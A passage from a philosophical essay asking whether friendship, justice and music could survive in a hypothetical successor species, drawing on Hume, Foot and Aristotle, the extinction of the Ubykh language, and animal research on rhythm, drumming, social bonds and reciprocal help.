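David Hume's chapter *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, from *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), explains why creatures like us have justice. It begins by saying that nature seems crueller to human beings than to any other animal, because it gives them countless needs and limited means of meeting them. A lion needs a lot of meat but is strong and fast enough to get it, and a sheep is weak but eats grass, which is easy to get. A human being needs food, clothes and shelter, and can't easily get any of them alone. People therefore live together, divide up the work and help one another through accidents. Once they do, they quarrel over possessions, because there isn't enough for everyone and most people favour their own family and friends. They develop rules of justice to settle these quarrels.

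In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume tests this account by changing the conditions. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother to mark off property. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, the rules would again be useless. In a shipwreck or a famine, where keeping the rules would mean death, people stop keeping them. He also imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to resist. He thinks we ought to treat them gently, but strictly speaking would owe them no justice.

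Many readers find that last conclusion repellent, and a striker would have special reason to reject it. People often strike because each is too weak to resist alone, and they think they are owed justice even before they have the power to demand it. But the rest of Hume's account explains solidarity quite well. Creatures would have little to strike about if nothing were scarce or if they were too generous to wrong one another, and they wouldn't strike on behalf of strangers if they cared only for their relatives.

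None of these conditions is specific to human beings. The animals in the opening case keep food stores, so food must sometimes run short. One group robs another, so their generosity has limits, but others who have lost nothing stop work, so that generosity also extends beyond their own group. Hume says that man alone combines such great needs with such weakness, but he is comparing us only with animals he knew, such as lions, sheep and oxen. He gives no reason why a later species couldn't be just as needy and weak.

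### Wittgenstein's lion and Thompson's bobcat

Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we couldn't understand it. On one reading, this is because words mean something to us only when we share much else with the people who use them. Suppose a lion says of another lion, "he is my friend," and the next day drives him away without showing regret. We couldn't tell what the lion meant by "friend," even though we know the English word.

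Wittgenstein's remark about the lion may show that humans would struggle to recognise friendship in a successor species, but the successors could have it whether we recognised it or not. Schroeder, in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, places the lion beside another of Wittgenstein's remarks, which says that there are people whom someone feels he will never understand, and gives the example of how Englishwomen seem to Europeans. Shortly before the lion appears, Wittgenstein also describes arriving in a country with strange traditions and being unable to find one's feet with the people, even though one speaks their language. So the failure to understand that he has in mind also occurs between human beings, and Englishwomen had friends even if Europeans didn't understand them.

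The philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson connect goodness with forms of life more directly. Thompson calls sentences such as "The bobcat has four legs" *natural-historical judgments*. They describe how life goes for a kind of creature, and they can be true even if most individuals don't fit the description. "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true, although most mayflies die before they can breed. Because these judgments describe the life of a kind of creature, they also provide a standard for its members. Something is wrong with a bobcat that has only three legs, but having three legs would be no defect in a species that normally moved about on three.

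Foot applies the same pattern to conduct in *Natural Goodness* (2001). A wolf that shares the pack's food but doesn't join the hunt is defective. Human beings live by cooperating too, so a person who breaks promises lacks something that a human life requires. Bierson quotes one of her examples, which is based on "the long dependency of the human young". Parents may die while their children are small, so it matters a great deal that they can trust a friend's promise to raise the children.

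On this theory, human virtue depends on how human beings live. But the standard for any creature is its own species' form of life, so human friendship has no higher standing than another species' friendship. If the successors' young needed forty years to grow up, a promise to look after an orphan might matter even more to them than to us. If their young could feed themselves from birth, Foot's example wouldn't apply, though they might have other reasons to keep promises. A naturally solitary species would have no friendship, and by its own standard nothing would be wrong with it. A member of that species that kept seeking company might be ill.

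A believer in ideal goods would still say that a world of contented, solitary beings is poorer than ours. Foot's theory can't support that claim, and she would probably have been suspicious of it. She doubted that it makes sense to call one state of affairs simply better than another, apart from what is good for somebody or what some virtue requires.

### Which conditions only humans can meet

Many kinds of creature could meet some of the conditions these writers name, but other conditions are specifically human or historical.

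| Condition | Type | What depends on it | Who else could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited life | General | Having to choose what to spend time on | Any mortal species |
| Needing others, and being open to harm | General | Solidarity, and much of what friends do for each other | Most social species, but perhaps not a solitary one |
| Scarce goods and limited generosity | General | Justice, and so something for solidarity to defend | Any species that competes for resources and also cooperates |
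| A childhood of the human length and kind | Specifically human | Friendships that began at school; lullabies as we know them | Another species could grow up slowly, but not in quite this way |
| Human faces, hands and voices | Specifically human | A friend's smile; songs written for a tenor | Close relatives of humans, or deliberate copies |
| Descent from these ancestors and traditions | Historical | Being an heir of Schubert or of the Gdańsk strikers | Only a species that came from humans or learned from them |

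To show that only humans can have friendship, a condition must be one that friendship requires and that only humans can meet. Friendship may require needing others, but humans are not the only beings who can need others. Human faces come much closer to being something only humans can have, but friendship does not require seeing one. People who have been blind from birth make friends, and others have kept up friendships for decades by letter. Friendship does not require descent from human ancestors either, as in the case of the old friend with the unexpected DNA result.

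The mistake is easy to make when human beings are compared only with gods. Urquhart, in *Human Order*, says that virtue really matters only among human beings, "mortal, needy, and frail as they are", and then calls the virtues uniquely human. The first claim explains why Zeus can't be brave, but gives no reason to deny bravery to a mortal, needy and frail animal that had never heard of human beings. Aristotle adds beasts to the comparison, but only beasts that can't form moral concepts, whereas the successors can form them.

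A defender of the view could reply that how the conditions of human life fit together matters more than any one of them. Nussbaum thinks people from distant cultures can argue about justice, or be moved by Sophocles' *Antigone*, because they share so much, including mortality, the body, pleasure and pain, the helplessness of infancy, the need for company and a sense of humour. Any human baby, she points out, could have grown up in any human culture. One born in Lagos and adopted in Osaka will learn to laugh at Japanese jokes. A baby of the successor species might not learn to do this in any human home, so the difference between species could be much greater than the difference between cultures.

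This is a good reason not to assume that the successors' friendships would be much like ours, but it doesn't establish that they would have none. Nussbaum treats Greek pride and Christian humility as rival answers to the same question of how people should regard their own worth, even though the Greek ideal is to think oneself great and the Christian ideal is to think oneself small. If answers that different can be about the same thing, then humans and successors who disagreed about how often friends should meet, or whether they should touch, could both be talking about friendship.

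The overlap might still be only partial. Nussbaum notes that people can live without private property, and that the virtue of managing it generously might then have no place. She doubts, however, that changing society could remove the need for justice or courage as easily as Marx hoped, and suspects that removing one problem usually brings another. Friendship might likewise have no place among intelligent descendants of octopuses if they kept their ancestors' way of life, though they might still make music. Octopuses are mortal and easily hurt, but most live alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. Mortality alone therefore does not guarantee friendship, and anyone who wanted to know whether a particular successor had it would have to find out how it lived.

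### When a language dies

The successors might have friendship and music, but not the human varieties. Asking whether that matters is rather like asking what the world loses when a language dies and its speakers' descendants speak another one.

Ubykh was a language of the north-western Caucasus. Nearly all its speakers left for the Ottoman Empire after Russia conquered their land in 1864, and over the following generations their families switched to other languages, mainly Turkish. Tevfik Esenç, the last fluent speaker, died in 1992. Ubykh had around eighty consonants, more than three times as many as English, and only two or three vowels. Language itself was never in danger, but most people who hear the story think something was lost, though they may have different losses in mind.

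The speakers suffered the most obvious loss. An old man who can no longer joke in the language of his childhood has lost something even if his Turkish is perfect. The last human generation would suffer a similar loss when the choirs became too small to sing in parts, or when the last person who knew a family joke had nobody to tell it to. This gives those people a strong but partial reason to mind, and it doesn't show that anything is missing from the world once they have died.

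The value of diversity gives no reason to prefer human music to equally varied music made by another species. The world lost a language when Ubykh died out, but replacement substitutes one species' goods for another's. If human music stopped and the successors' began, the world would have one species' music both before and after. Over the whole of history, replacement even adds to diversity, because a history with human music followed by music made of electric fields contains something that a history with only human music lacks. Diversity would favour keeping humans if the successors were much more uniform than we are, for example if they had one language where we have about seven thousand. It would give an even stronger reason for humans and successors to live side by side.

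The loss of what only Ubykh could express bears most directly on a human variety. People could also say much of what they said in Ubykh in Turkish, such as that the river had risen or that a cousin was getting married. A translator would have more trouble with puns, or with a line of verse that depended on consonants Turkish doesn't have. Linguists recorded Ubykh stories, so some particular instances survive. But nobody will grow up speaking Ubykh and make up a new rhyme in it without thinking. Cohen's conservatism doesn't cover this loss of possible works, because the works never existed.

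Losing the human variety of music would be a similar loss on a larger scale. There would be no new songs for a human voice that has to stop for breath, and no new dances for creatures with two legs. This music would also be harder for outsiders to share, because a Turkish speaker could have learned Ubykh from Esenç, but no amount of study would let a creature without hearing enjoy a lullaby. Bierson observes that the value of Bach's concertos depends on how human beings process sound, and that this does not make them less valuable for their own sake. The same is true of human music as a whole, which is good in its own way even though only creatures with the right sort of hearing can enjoy it.

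Still, this loss is easy to exaggerate. Latin turned slowly into Italian, French and Spanish, and nobody now writes odes in it with the ease of a native speaker. Classicists may regret that, but hardly anyone thinks the change was a disaster or that people should have prevented it. Italian can't do everything Latin could, but it gave Dante a new way of writing. If losing a way of expressing things were terrible in itself, every generation whose speech drifted from its grandparents' would have done something terrible. The loss of Ubykh seems sadder mainly because of what happened to the people who spoke it.

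So a human variety has some value that an equally good variety wouldn't replace. But the successors' variety would have the same sort of value, and humans could no more enter into it than the successors could enter into ours. A grandmother who grew up with Ubykh lullabies might have been sad to hear her grandchildren fall asleep to Turkish ones, but the grandchildren still had lullabies.

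## Music in humans and other species

A Turkish lullaby is clearly as much music as a Ubykh one, but it is less clear that the animals in the opening case are making music when they gather in the evenings. The word "music" might apply only to what humans do, or music might require an ability or a pleasure that other species lack.

### What counts as music

Philosophers usually start by defining music as organised sound, then narrow the definition because speech, Morse code and animal calls are organised too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Music* (2007) describes two ways to narrow it, either by requiring musical features such as pitch and rhythm or by requiring some connection with aesthetic experience.

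The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Perspectives in the Philosophy of Music* quotes Jerrold Levinson's definition of music as sound that a person organises in time to enrich or intensify experience. People must engage with it actively, by listening, dancing or performing, and attend to the sounds largely as sounds, which rules out spoken poetry. Andrew Kania's definition relies on musical features instead. He counts as music any event that someone intentionally produces or organises to be heard, if they also intend either that it have features such as pitch or rhythm or that people listen for such features. The second option lets in Yoko Ono's *Toilet Piece*, the sound of a flushing toilet.

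Neither definition mentions human beings. Levinson says "by a person", but philosophers often use "person" for any creature that can reason and is aware of itself, so an intelligent successor could be one, though a nightingale probably couldn't. Kania requires only certain intentions, so even a nightingale would make music if it had them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reasonable to assume that music requires human agency, and uses this assumption to exclude birdsong, howling wind and heartbeats. But requiring an agent of any species would also exclude the wind and heartbeats, and whether to exclude birdsong is part of the dispute.

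Levinson and Kania disagree about Muzak, the background music that shops play to influence customers' moods. By Levinson's definition, it isn't music. Kania thinks it is bad music and that Levinson confuses classifying something with evaluating it. Kania seems right about what the word "music" covers, but someone who asks whether music would survive humanity is asking about something worth having. A species that played Muzak in the background and never listened to anything would have music in Kania's sense, but very little of what makes music worth having. When asking whether another species could replace human music, it therefore makes more sense to consider only sound that creatures value for its own sake, although this excludes some things that are certainly music.

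Jonathan McKeown-Green doubts that definitions like these can be future-proof, because composers keep changing what people are willing to call music. His doubt applies even more to another species. If the successors' evening sounds didn't fit a definition that philosophers had based on Schubert and Yoko Ono, the sounds might still have what makes Schubert worth hearing.

Stravinsky said that some of the first music he remembered was the sound of icebergs cracking. *A Philosophical Account of Listening Musically* takes such experiences seriously and questions whether anyone can say which sounds are appropriate for them. If listening can be musical even when nobody made the sounds, a species that never sang could still have part of what is good about music by listening to ice or rain. But it would have no composers and none of the pleasure of singing with others.

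### What human societies share

A feature that some human music lacks can't be a requirement for music. In 2019, Samuel Mehr and colleagues published the Natural History of Song, which combines nearly 5,000 written descriptions of singing in 60 societies with 118 recordings from 86 societies. They found music in every society they checked, and listeners could often tell a lullaby from a dance song without knowing where it came from.

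*Group singing is globally dominant and associated with social context* uses the written descriptions to measure how often people sing together. People sang in groups in 65 per cent of the 2,581 descriptions that contained this information, and in 67 per cent of 5,776 songs from another collection, the Global Jukebox. Among Global Jukebox societies with at least ten songs, 22 per cent had no solo singing in the sample. A solitary species might still sing, but without the group singing that seems to be usual among humans.

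*The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography* cites evidence that people can understand something of music from unfamiliar cultures, and that certain rhythms are common around the world. It also cites work by Josh McDermott and Nori Jacoby on differences between cultures that would surprise many Western musicians. McDermott and colleagues played chords to the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Most Western listeners prefer consonant chords to dissonant ones, but the Tsimane' found both about equally pleasant. Jacoby and colleagues asked people to sing back notes that were too high for them. Americans tended to sing the same note in a lower octave, but the Tsimane' generally didn't.

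The Tsimane' have their own songs without a preference for consonance or a sense that notes an octave apart are equivalent, so music requires neither. A successor species that lacked both would not be less musical for that reason.

Individual people also differ in how much they enjoy music. Researchers in Barcelona studied people with *musical anhedonia*, who get little or no pleasure from it. The people they tested could hear tunes and recognise sad or happy pieces, and they responded normally to the chance of winning money. People can therefore hear music accurately without enjoying it, and an animal could likewise keep perfect time without liking what it heard.

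### Keeping a beat

Snowball, a sulphur-crested cockatoo, became famous for dancing to the Backstreet Boys. In 2009, Aniruddh Patel and colleagues played him one of the group's songs at eleven speeds. He adjusted his head bobs to match, but kept time only for stretches. His ability may have depended on living with humans. *Vocal learning as a preadaptation for the evolution of human beat perception* points out that animals need to hear rhythmic sound before they can move in time to it, and that parrots in human homes hear it in music.

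The nonhuman animal that keeps time most accurately is a California sea lion called Ronan. When she was three, her trainers began rewarding her with fish for bobbing her head in time to a metronome, and she learned in at most ninety sessions. She had practised at only two speeds, but *Rhythmic cognition in humans and animals* reports that she then kept time at five new speeds and with recorded music. When the researchers left out a beat, she bobbed anyway, so she wasn't simply reacting to each sound.

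Cook, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor synchronization to rhythm in an experienced sea lion*, tested Ronan again at fifteen. They compared her with ten undergraduates, none of them musicians, who kept time by chopping the air with one arm, a movement about as large as her head bob. The metronome ran at 112, 120 and 128 beats a minute. Ronan's intervals were steadier than any student's at all three speeds. At 128 beats a minute, her average timing was closer to the beat than eight of the ten students', and no student outperformed her on all four measures.

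The comparison wasn't quite even, since Ronan had taken part in about 700 rhythm sessions and the students had never practised the arm movement. Cook and colleagues answer that the students had spent their whole lives around music, and that children also take years to learn to keep a beat. This is a good answer to the objection that Ronan's ability doesn't count because she had to learn it. But the test used only metronomes, and she got a fish for each trial, so it is evidence about her capacity for rhythm, not about whether she enjoys music.

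Whether monkeys can keep a beat is more controversial. In *Monkeys have rhythm*, Rajendran, Prado and colleagues (2026) had two macaques and eighteen people tap to songs, to scrambled versions of songs and, in a third experiment, however they liked. The macaques had learned to tap for juice, according to Nautilus' *These Monkeys Hint at an Evolutionary Musical Mystery*. Rajendran and colleagues conclude that macaques can tap to the beat of real music, and choose to do so even when other strategies are available.

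McBride, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data show that macaques do not synchronize to a beat* that the macaques' taps don't line up with the downbeat and don't clearly move when the researchers shift the music. Similarly, someone who claps halfway between the beats all through a song has the right speed but isn't clapping on the beat. In *Manifolds in the Medial Premotor Cortex During Switching From Attending to Tapping*, the macaque laboratory describes the same behaviour more favourably, saying that the monkeys freely choose when to tap within each beat and then stick to it. Neither side denies that the monkeys can follow the speed of a song. They disagree mostly about how much more it takes to hear a beat.

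Háden and Honing (2026), in *Critical Review on the Development and Evolution of Beat Perception*, side with the critics, one of whom is Honing. People tapped along without training, but the macaques needed a great deal of it and showed signs of effort and frustration. Háden and Honing infer that macaques don't find keeping time to music rewarding in itself, although humans often do.

Wild chimpanzees drum, without training, on the large roots that spread from the base of some trees. Eleuteri, van der Werff and colleagues analysed 371 drumming bouts from eleven communities, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Discover That Chimps Drum Rhythmically*. Their paper, *Chimpanzee drumming shows rhythmicity and subspecies variation* (2025), reports that western chimpanzees space their hits evenly, while eastern ones alternate longer and shorter gaps. So chimpanzees can produce their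 own rhythms, even if they are poor at following an external one.

Háden and Honing think that many species notice when sounds are regular but that few can predict a beat and move with it at different speeds. They add that researchers have tested very few species. Even if the ability is rare, Snowball the cockatoo and Ronan the sea lion suggest that it isn't exclusively human. Some music doesn't need it either. Plainchant and the slow opening section of an Indian raga have no steady beat.

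### Whether other animals enjoy it

In 2007, Josh McDermott and Marc Hauser put tamarins and marmosets, small South American monkeys, in an apparatus where the animals chose what they heard by moving from one side to the other. The monkeys preferred slow music to fast music, but they preferred silence to slow music. People in a similar test preferred music to silence.

This is direct evidence about enjoyment, but only enjoyment of human music. If a person left the room whenever someone played recordings of tamarin calls, that wouldn't show that humans dislike music.

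Snowball the cockatoo may well enjoy human music. A later study counted fourteen different movements in his dancing to two pop songs, including foot lifts and head swings. Nobody had deliberately taught him these movements, and he didn't get food for dancing. But his owner encouraged him, so he may have been enjoying her company as much as the songs.

Another approach is to test whether humans like the same sounds as other animals. For *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, James, Woolley and colleagues (2026) collected 110 pairs of sounds from sixteen species, mostly courtship songs and calls. Earlier experiments had shown which sound in each pair the animals preferred. A female túngara frog, for example, chooses a male's call with an added flourish over a plain one about 84 per cent of the time. In an online game, 4,196 people then picked the sound they liked more.

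People agreed with the animals slightly more often than chance would predict, and the agreement grew with the strength of the animals' own preference.

| Pairs included | How often people chose the sound the animals preferred |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 54.0 per cent |
| Pairs where the animals preferred one sound by at least 2 to 1 | 56.4 per cent |
| Pairs where the animals preferred one sound by at least 3 to 1 | 59.5 per cent |

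Random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. People also answered about a twentieth of a second faster when they agreed with the animals. Musicians and birdwatchers agreed with the animals no more often than anyone else, but people who spent more time listening to music agreed more often.

James and colleagues see this as confirming Darwin's hunch that some animals have nearly the same taste for beauty as humans do. "Nearly the same" overstates a result of 54 per cent. It's also uncertain how much a frog's choice has in common with a person's liking for a song, since a frog that hops towards one loudspeaker rather than another may feel no pleasure. The study does make it less likely that human taste in sounds is completely unique to humans, since even insects and frogs share a little of it. That is some reason to expect that another species' music, if it used sounds humans could hear,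 wouldn't strike us as mere noise.

### Signals and songs

An obvious objection to calling any of this music is that the animals are sending signals. Male frogs call to attract females, and chimpanzees drum to communicate with others, some of them far away. At Boé in Guinea-Bissau, chimpanzees also throw stones at trees. *Stone-assisted drumming in Western chimpanzees* (van Loon, Heitkönig and colleagues, 2025) used camera traps to test whether the stone throwing serves the same purposes as drumming by hand and foot, namely long-distance communication and male display.

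Male humpback whales are a harder case. All the males in a population sing much the same long song, which changes over the years, and new songs have spread from one population to another across the South Pacific. In 2025, Inbal Arnon and colleagues reported that the parts of humpback song follow a statistical pattern found in the words of human languages, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. This is evidence about how the whales structure and learn their songs, but not about whether they enjoy singing. The males sing mostly in the breeding season, so their song, though elaborate, could be a signal too.

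But human music also has uses. Lullabies are meant to send babies to sleep, marches keep soldiers in step, and people have long courted one another with songs. If having a use disqualified a sound from being music, much of what humans sing and play wouldn't count. In *Four principles of bio-musicology*, the biologist Tecumseh Fitch defines instrumental music as making communicative signals with sound by means other than the voice. This definition is too broad to pick out anything especially valuable, since it includes knocking on a door, but it allows a sound to be both a signal and music.

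The objection also confuses why singing evolved with why an individual animal sings. Singing may have evolved because females mated with the best singers, but it doesn't follow that a male sings in order to mate. People have an appetite because their ancestors needed food, but they often eat dessert because they enjoy it. A bird might similarly sing because singing feels good. This answers the objection, but it isn't evidence that birds enjoy singing. Better evidence would come from an animal that made patterned sounds when there was nobody to attract, warn or impress.

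A captive chimpanzee called Barney may have made music. *Chimpanzee drumming* (Dufour, Poulin and Sterck, 2015) describes how he spontaneously drummed on an upturned plastic barrel with the even timing of human drumming, outside any of the situations in which chimpanzees usually make noise. Dufour, Pasquaretta and colleagues later recorded how his colony ordinarily made noise with objects, and his drumming stood out by comparison (*The Extraordinary Nature of Barney's Drumming*, 2017).

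El Periódico's *Un chimpancé que toca y vocaliza abre nuevas pistas* (2026) reports that Yuko Hattori and colleagues recorded 89 spontaneous performances by Ayumu, a 26-year-old male chimpanzee at Kyoto University, between February 2023 and March 2025. He pulls boards out of a walkway, then bangs, drags and throws them while calling out. The order of the sounds isn't random, and he keeps a steadier tempo with the boards than chimpanzees do with their hands or feet. He also sometimes makes a "play face", an expression associated with positive emotion that chimpanzees don't usually show during vocal displays.

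Of all the animal studies, this one comes closest to showing music for its own sake, though it leaves some doubt about what Ayumu is enjoying. Tearing up a walkway might be fun for a chimpanzee even if the boards made no sound, which researchers could test by giving him silent boards. His calls also resemble an ordinary chimpanzee display, and the researchers have yet to study how the rest of his group reacts. Both Ayumu and Barney lived in captivity, where an intelligent animal has a lot of time to fill. That needn't count against them, because humans with spare time have also taken up drumming.

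The animals in the opening case make sounds only for the sake of making and hearing them, so the objection about signals doesn't apply to them. If Ayumu does the same even occasionally, those animals are less far-fetched than they may have seemed.

### Other ears and another sense of time

Suppose the successors hear only sounds between 20,000 and 200,000 hertz, just above the human range. They also take in ten times as much per second as we do, so one minute seems as long to them as ten minutes seem to us. They find a recording of *Winterreise* and want to know what humans heard in it.

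If they played the recording at normal speed, they would hear almost nothing. Even if they could hear it, the seventy minutes of music would seem to them to last nearly twelve hours. Speeding up the recording would raise the pitch and shorten the music, but no single speed would correct both. At 256 times the normal speed, every note would rise by eight octaves, because each octave doubles the frequency. The singer would then be audible, but the whole cycle would last about sixteen seconds, which would seem to them like less than three minutes.

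They would therefore have to change pitch and speed separately. An engineer could raise every note by eight octaves and play the music ten times as fast. The cycle would then take seven minutes and seem to last seventy. A baritone's notes, between about 100 and 400 hertz, would move to between 25,600 and 102,400 hertz, well within their hearing. But anything above about 780 hertz in the original would move above 200,000 hertz, too high for them to hear. They would lose the piano's higher notes and most of the singer's overtones, the faint higher frequencies that give a voice its colour and help listeners tell one vowel from another.

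| What a human listener may value | What the successors get |
|---|---|
| The shape of the melody | The same steps up and down, in the same proportions |
| The rhythm | The same proportions between long and short notes |
| Harmony between voice and piano | The lower part of it, with the top of the piano missing |
| The sound of a particular singer's voice | Very little |
| Müller's words | Sounds in a foreign language, with many of the vowels blurred |
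| The walking pace of the first song | A pulse ten times as fast as a human walker's |

The successors could appreciate much of what makes the music good, whether or not the engineer's version is still the same work as *Winterreise*. They could follow a theme as it returned in another key, notice when the piano part conflicted with the singer's, and be surprised where Schubert meant people to be surprised. Those pleasures depend on proportions between sounds, which the engineer has kept.

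But the successors would need minds that picked up those proportions. A species that cared only about exact pitches, as people care about exact shades when matching paint, might not notice that a tune was the same in another key. Even the eight-octave shift relies on hearing notes an octave apart as equivalent, which varies among humans; the Tsimane' didn't generally do so. A species with an acute ear for pitch but little memory for the order of notes might prefer a single rich chord, held for what seemed to it like an hour.

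Other pleasures depend on having a human body. The first song in *Winterreise* describes a man walking away from a house at night, and the piano keeps a steady walking rhythm. People who have walked home in the cold hardly need this explained. *An ecological approach to measuring synchronization abilities across the animal kingdom* finds that the natural speed of movement varies widely between species and is often far from the tempos humans prefer. Wild sea lions bark about 126 times a minute, and Ronan, a captive sea lion, has kept time best at just over 120 beats a minute. If the successors were small animals that took ten steps for each of ours, the song might still make them think of walking. If they swam, they would have to learn about walking without having done it.

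The psychologist Charles Snowdon and the composer David Teie wrote music for cotton-top tamarins, using the pitches, speeds and patterns of the monkeys' own calls. Human music had little effect on the tamarins, but pieces based on friendly calls left them calmer, and pieces based on threats left them more agitated. So the monkeys' indifference to human music doesn't show that they are indifferent to patterned sound in general. But the tamarins may have become calmer without enjoying the music, and the threat-based pieces may have agitated them only because they imitated alarm calls, much as humans would react to a piece made of screams.

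Humans could also listen to the successors' music. People who study bats already slow down recordings of their calls to make them audible, and doing the same with the successors' singing would let us hear it. Human listeners might come to love some of it, but they would probably fail to appreciate whatever depended on the singers' bodies and childhoods, and they might admire pieces the successors consider poor. In a study by James and colleagues, humans preferred the songs of male zebra finches that had grown up without a tutor, whereas female finches prefer males that had learned from one.

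## Friendship and solidarity in humans and other species

Researchers can record a finch's song and play it to people, but they can't share a finch's attachments in a similar way. Two horses may graze side by side for ten years without observers being sure that either cares how the other is doing. Whether the horses are friends depends partly on facts about horses and partly on what friendship requires.

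### What friendship requires

Most later definitions of friendship build on Aristotle's. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and each knows that the other does. He points out that nobody can be friends with wine, because a drinker hopes the wine keeps only so that he can drink it. Two people who have never met may admire each other, but they aren't friends if neither knows how the other feels.

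Aristotle distinguishes three kinds of friendship, based on usefulness, pleasure or good character. He thinks only people who love each other's character are friends in the full sense, and that such friendships are rare and take time. On the philosopher John Cooper's reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Aristotle thinks even business partners wish each other well for the other's own sake, because usefulness is the cause of their goodwill and not its aim. For example, two market traders who have minded each other's stalls for years may each be glad when the other's daughter marries, although neither gains from it. If Cooper is right, a companion that is useful to an animal can also matter to it in other ways.

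Aristotle doesn't think friendship is exclusively human. His word for it, *philia*, also covers family affection, and he says that birds and most other animals feel it for their young. But he thinks friendship is impossible when one party is as far above the other as a god is above a human. This raises a puzzle, because people want the best for their friends, and becoming a god would seem to be the best of all, but a friend who became a god would no longer be a friend. He answers that we wish our friends whatever is good for them as human beings. This argument only concerns friendship between unequals. If the successors were as far above humans as Zeus, no human could be friends with them, but they could still be friends with one another.

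According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost every philosophical account of friendship requires friends to care about each other for the other's sake, and many also discuss intimacy and shared activity. People use the word more loosely in everyday speech, and will call a tennis partner a friend while knowing little about his life. But losing a tennis partner is mostly an inconvenience, so someone who asks whether friendship would outlast humanity probably means a closer relationship.

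In his essay on friendship, Montaigne writes that if pressed to say why he loved Étienne de La Boétie, who had died young, he could only answer, "Because it was he, because it was I." He thought a friendship like theirs might occur once in three centuries, and that women generally weren't steady enough for one. His view of women is a reason to be cautious about ruling out other creatures as friends.

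Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argue in *Friendship and the Self* (1998) that close friends let each other direct and interpret them, which may help explain how one person could come to matter so much to another. In one of their examples, Judy teases John about always wanting to be right. He had never noticed this about himself, but he sees her point, and it becomes a running joke between them. After thirty years of this, each friend has partly shaped who the other is. A stranger with all of Judy's good qualities wouldn't know the joke and wouldn't have changed John.

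Philosophers also ask whether it is all right to "trade up" when somebody better comes along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the main questions about friendship. A man who dropped his friends whenever he met someone wittier would have plenty of good company, but he probably wouldn't have close friends. So friendship is valuable partly because friends don't treat each other as replaceable.

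Individual friends are irreplaceable to each other, but it doesn't follow that no other species could replace human friendship. No other human ever took La Boétie's place for Montaigne. If one of the animals in the opening case lost its companion of forty years, it could give Montaigne's answer about her, and the answer would be as true as his. Friendship is a general kind of good, and in any species that had it, each friendship would be irreplaceable to the friends themselves.

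### Bonds that last for years

Some horses, elephants, hyenas, dolphins, monkeys and chimpanzees keep the same companions for years, often unrelated ones. Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney, who studied wild baboons in Botswana, see the beginnings of human social understanding in such animals. In *Affiliation, empathy, and the origins of theory of mind* (2013), they argue that even the most complex understanding of other minds grows out of an unconscious, reflexive sense of what others intend and feel. This would explain how a baboon could notice that a companion was upset, but it could notice this without caring, just as a bully can recognize a victim's distress.

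Most of the research on baboons measures how bonds affect survival. In 2003, Joan Silk and colleagues reported that the infants of more sociable mothers were more likely to survive, based on sixteen years of data on wild baboons at Amboseli in Kenya. *Network connections, dyadic bonds and fitness in wild female baboons* summarises similar results from Botswana, where females with the strongest ties to other females had more surviving offspring, and those with the strongest and most lasting ties to their top partners lived longer. Neither rank nor the presence of relatives fully explained who had strong bonds.

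The finding about infants now looks doubtful, at least for Amboseli. In *Re-evaluating the relationship between female social bonds and infant survival*, Creighton, Lerch and colleagues (2024), including Silk, noticed that the causation might be reversed. Female baboons are drawn to young infants and groom their mothers, but visit less if the infant dies. A mother whose infant lives will therefore seem more sociable over the following months, even if her sociability did nothing to keep it alive. In samples of more than 800 infants, the apparent benefit of a mother's ties to other females depended on when the researchers measured those ties.

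| When researchers measured the mother's ties to other females | Infants of more sociable mothers |
|---|---|
| During pregnancy | No clear difference |
| In the first six months after birth | Died less often |
| Seven to twelve months after birth | No clear difference |
| In the six months before the infant's death or first birthday | Died more often |

Creighton and colleagues then randomly assigned each mother a record of sociability and adjusted it only for whether and when her infant had died. Sociability could not affect survival in these invented data, yet the same sort of pattern appeared. Once they allowed for this problem, they found no good evidence that a mother's sociability helps her infant.

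The evidence about adults is better, though mixed. *Social bonds, social status and survival in wild baboons* finds that Amboseli baboons of both sexes survive better if they have stronger bonds. At any given age, males with strong bonds to females had a 28 per cent lower risk of dying than males with weak ones. But Thompson and Cords (2018), in *Stronger social bonds do not always predict greater longevity*, followed 83 female monkeys of another species for two to eight years each and found a higher risk of death among some females who had strong bonds but kept changing partners. Duke University's *It Takes a Village* reports that chimpanzee mothers at Gombe in Tanzania were more likely to raise an infant if they were better connected to other females in the year before its birth, even without relatives around. This result avoids the main problem with the baboon data, because an unborn infant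 can't attract company for its mother.

As with singing, we can't tell from a bond's benefits why an animal maintains it. A baboon might or might not care about her grooming partner, whether strong bonds double her lifespan or do nothing for her survival.

### Favours returned

A common vampire bat that fails to feed for two or three nights can starve. In 2013, Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson reported an experiment in which they removed twenty captive bats from their group one at a time, kept each one hungry and then returned it. Other bats often fed the hungry bat by bringing up some of their own blood meal. The amount of food a bat had received from another was a better predictor of how much it gave in return than kinship was. Donors often started the feeding, so the hungry bats weren't simply pressuring them into it. In a later experiment, Carter and colleagues housed bats from distant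 places together. Strangers tended to groom each other more and more before one first gave the other food. Human friendships may build in a similar way, with people meeting for coffee several times before either asks to borrow money.

Groups of bats that had spent nearly two years in the laboratory kept many of their relationships after researchers released them, so those attachments didn't depend on sharing a cage. These relationships are close to what Aristotle meant by a friendship of usefulness. The experiments don't show whether a bat that gives food wants the hungry bat to be well or only does what has benefited the donor before.

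Superb starlings may take years to return a favour, as Earl, Carter and colleagues found in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (2025). These birds live in groups of seven to sixty in central Kenya, and breeding pairs depend on helpers to feed chicks and guard the nest. The researchers watched 563 helpers at 410 nests across forty breeding seasons in twenty years. Birds favoured their relatives but also helped many non-relatives, sometimes even when relatives had a nest on the same day. They helped particular non-relatives repeatedly rather than spreading their help evenly among those in the group.

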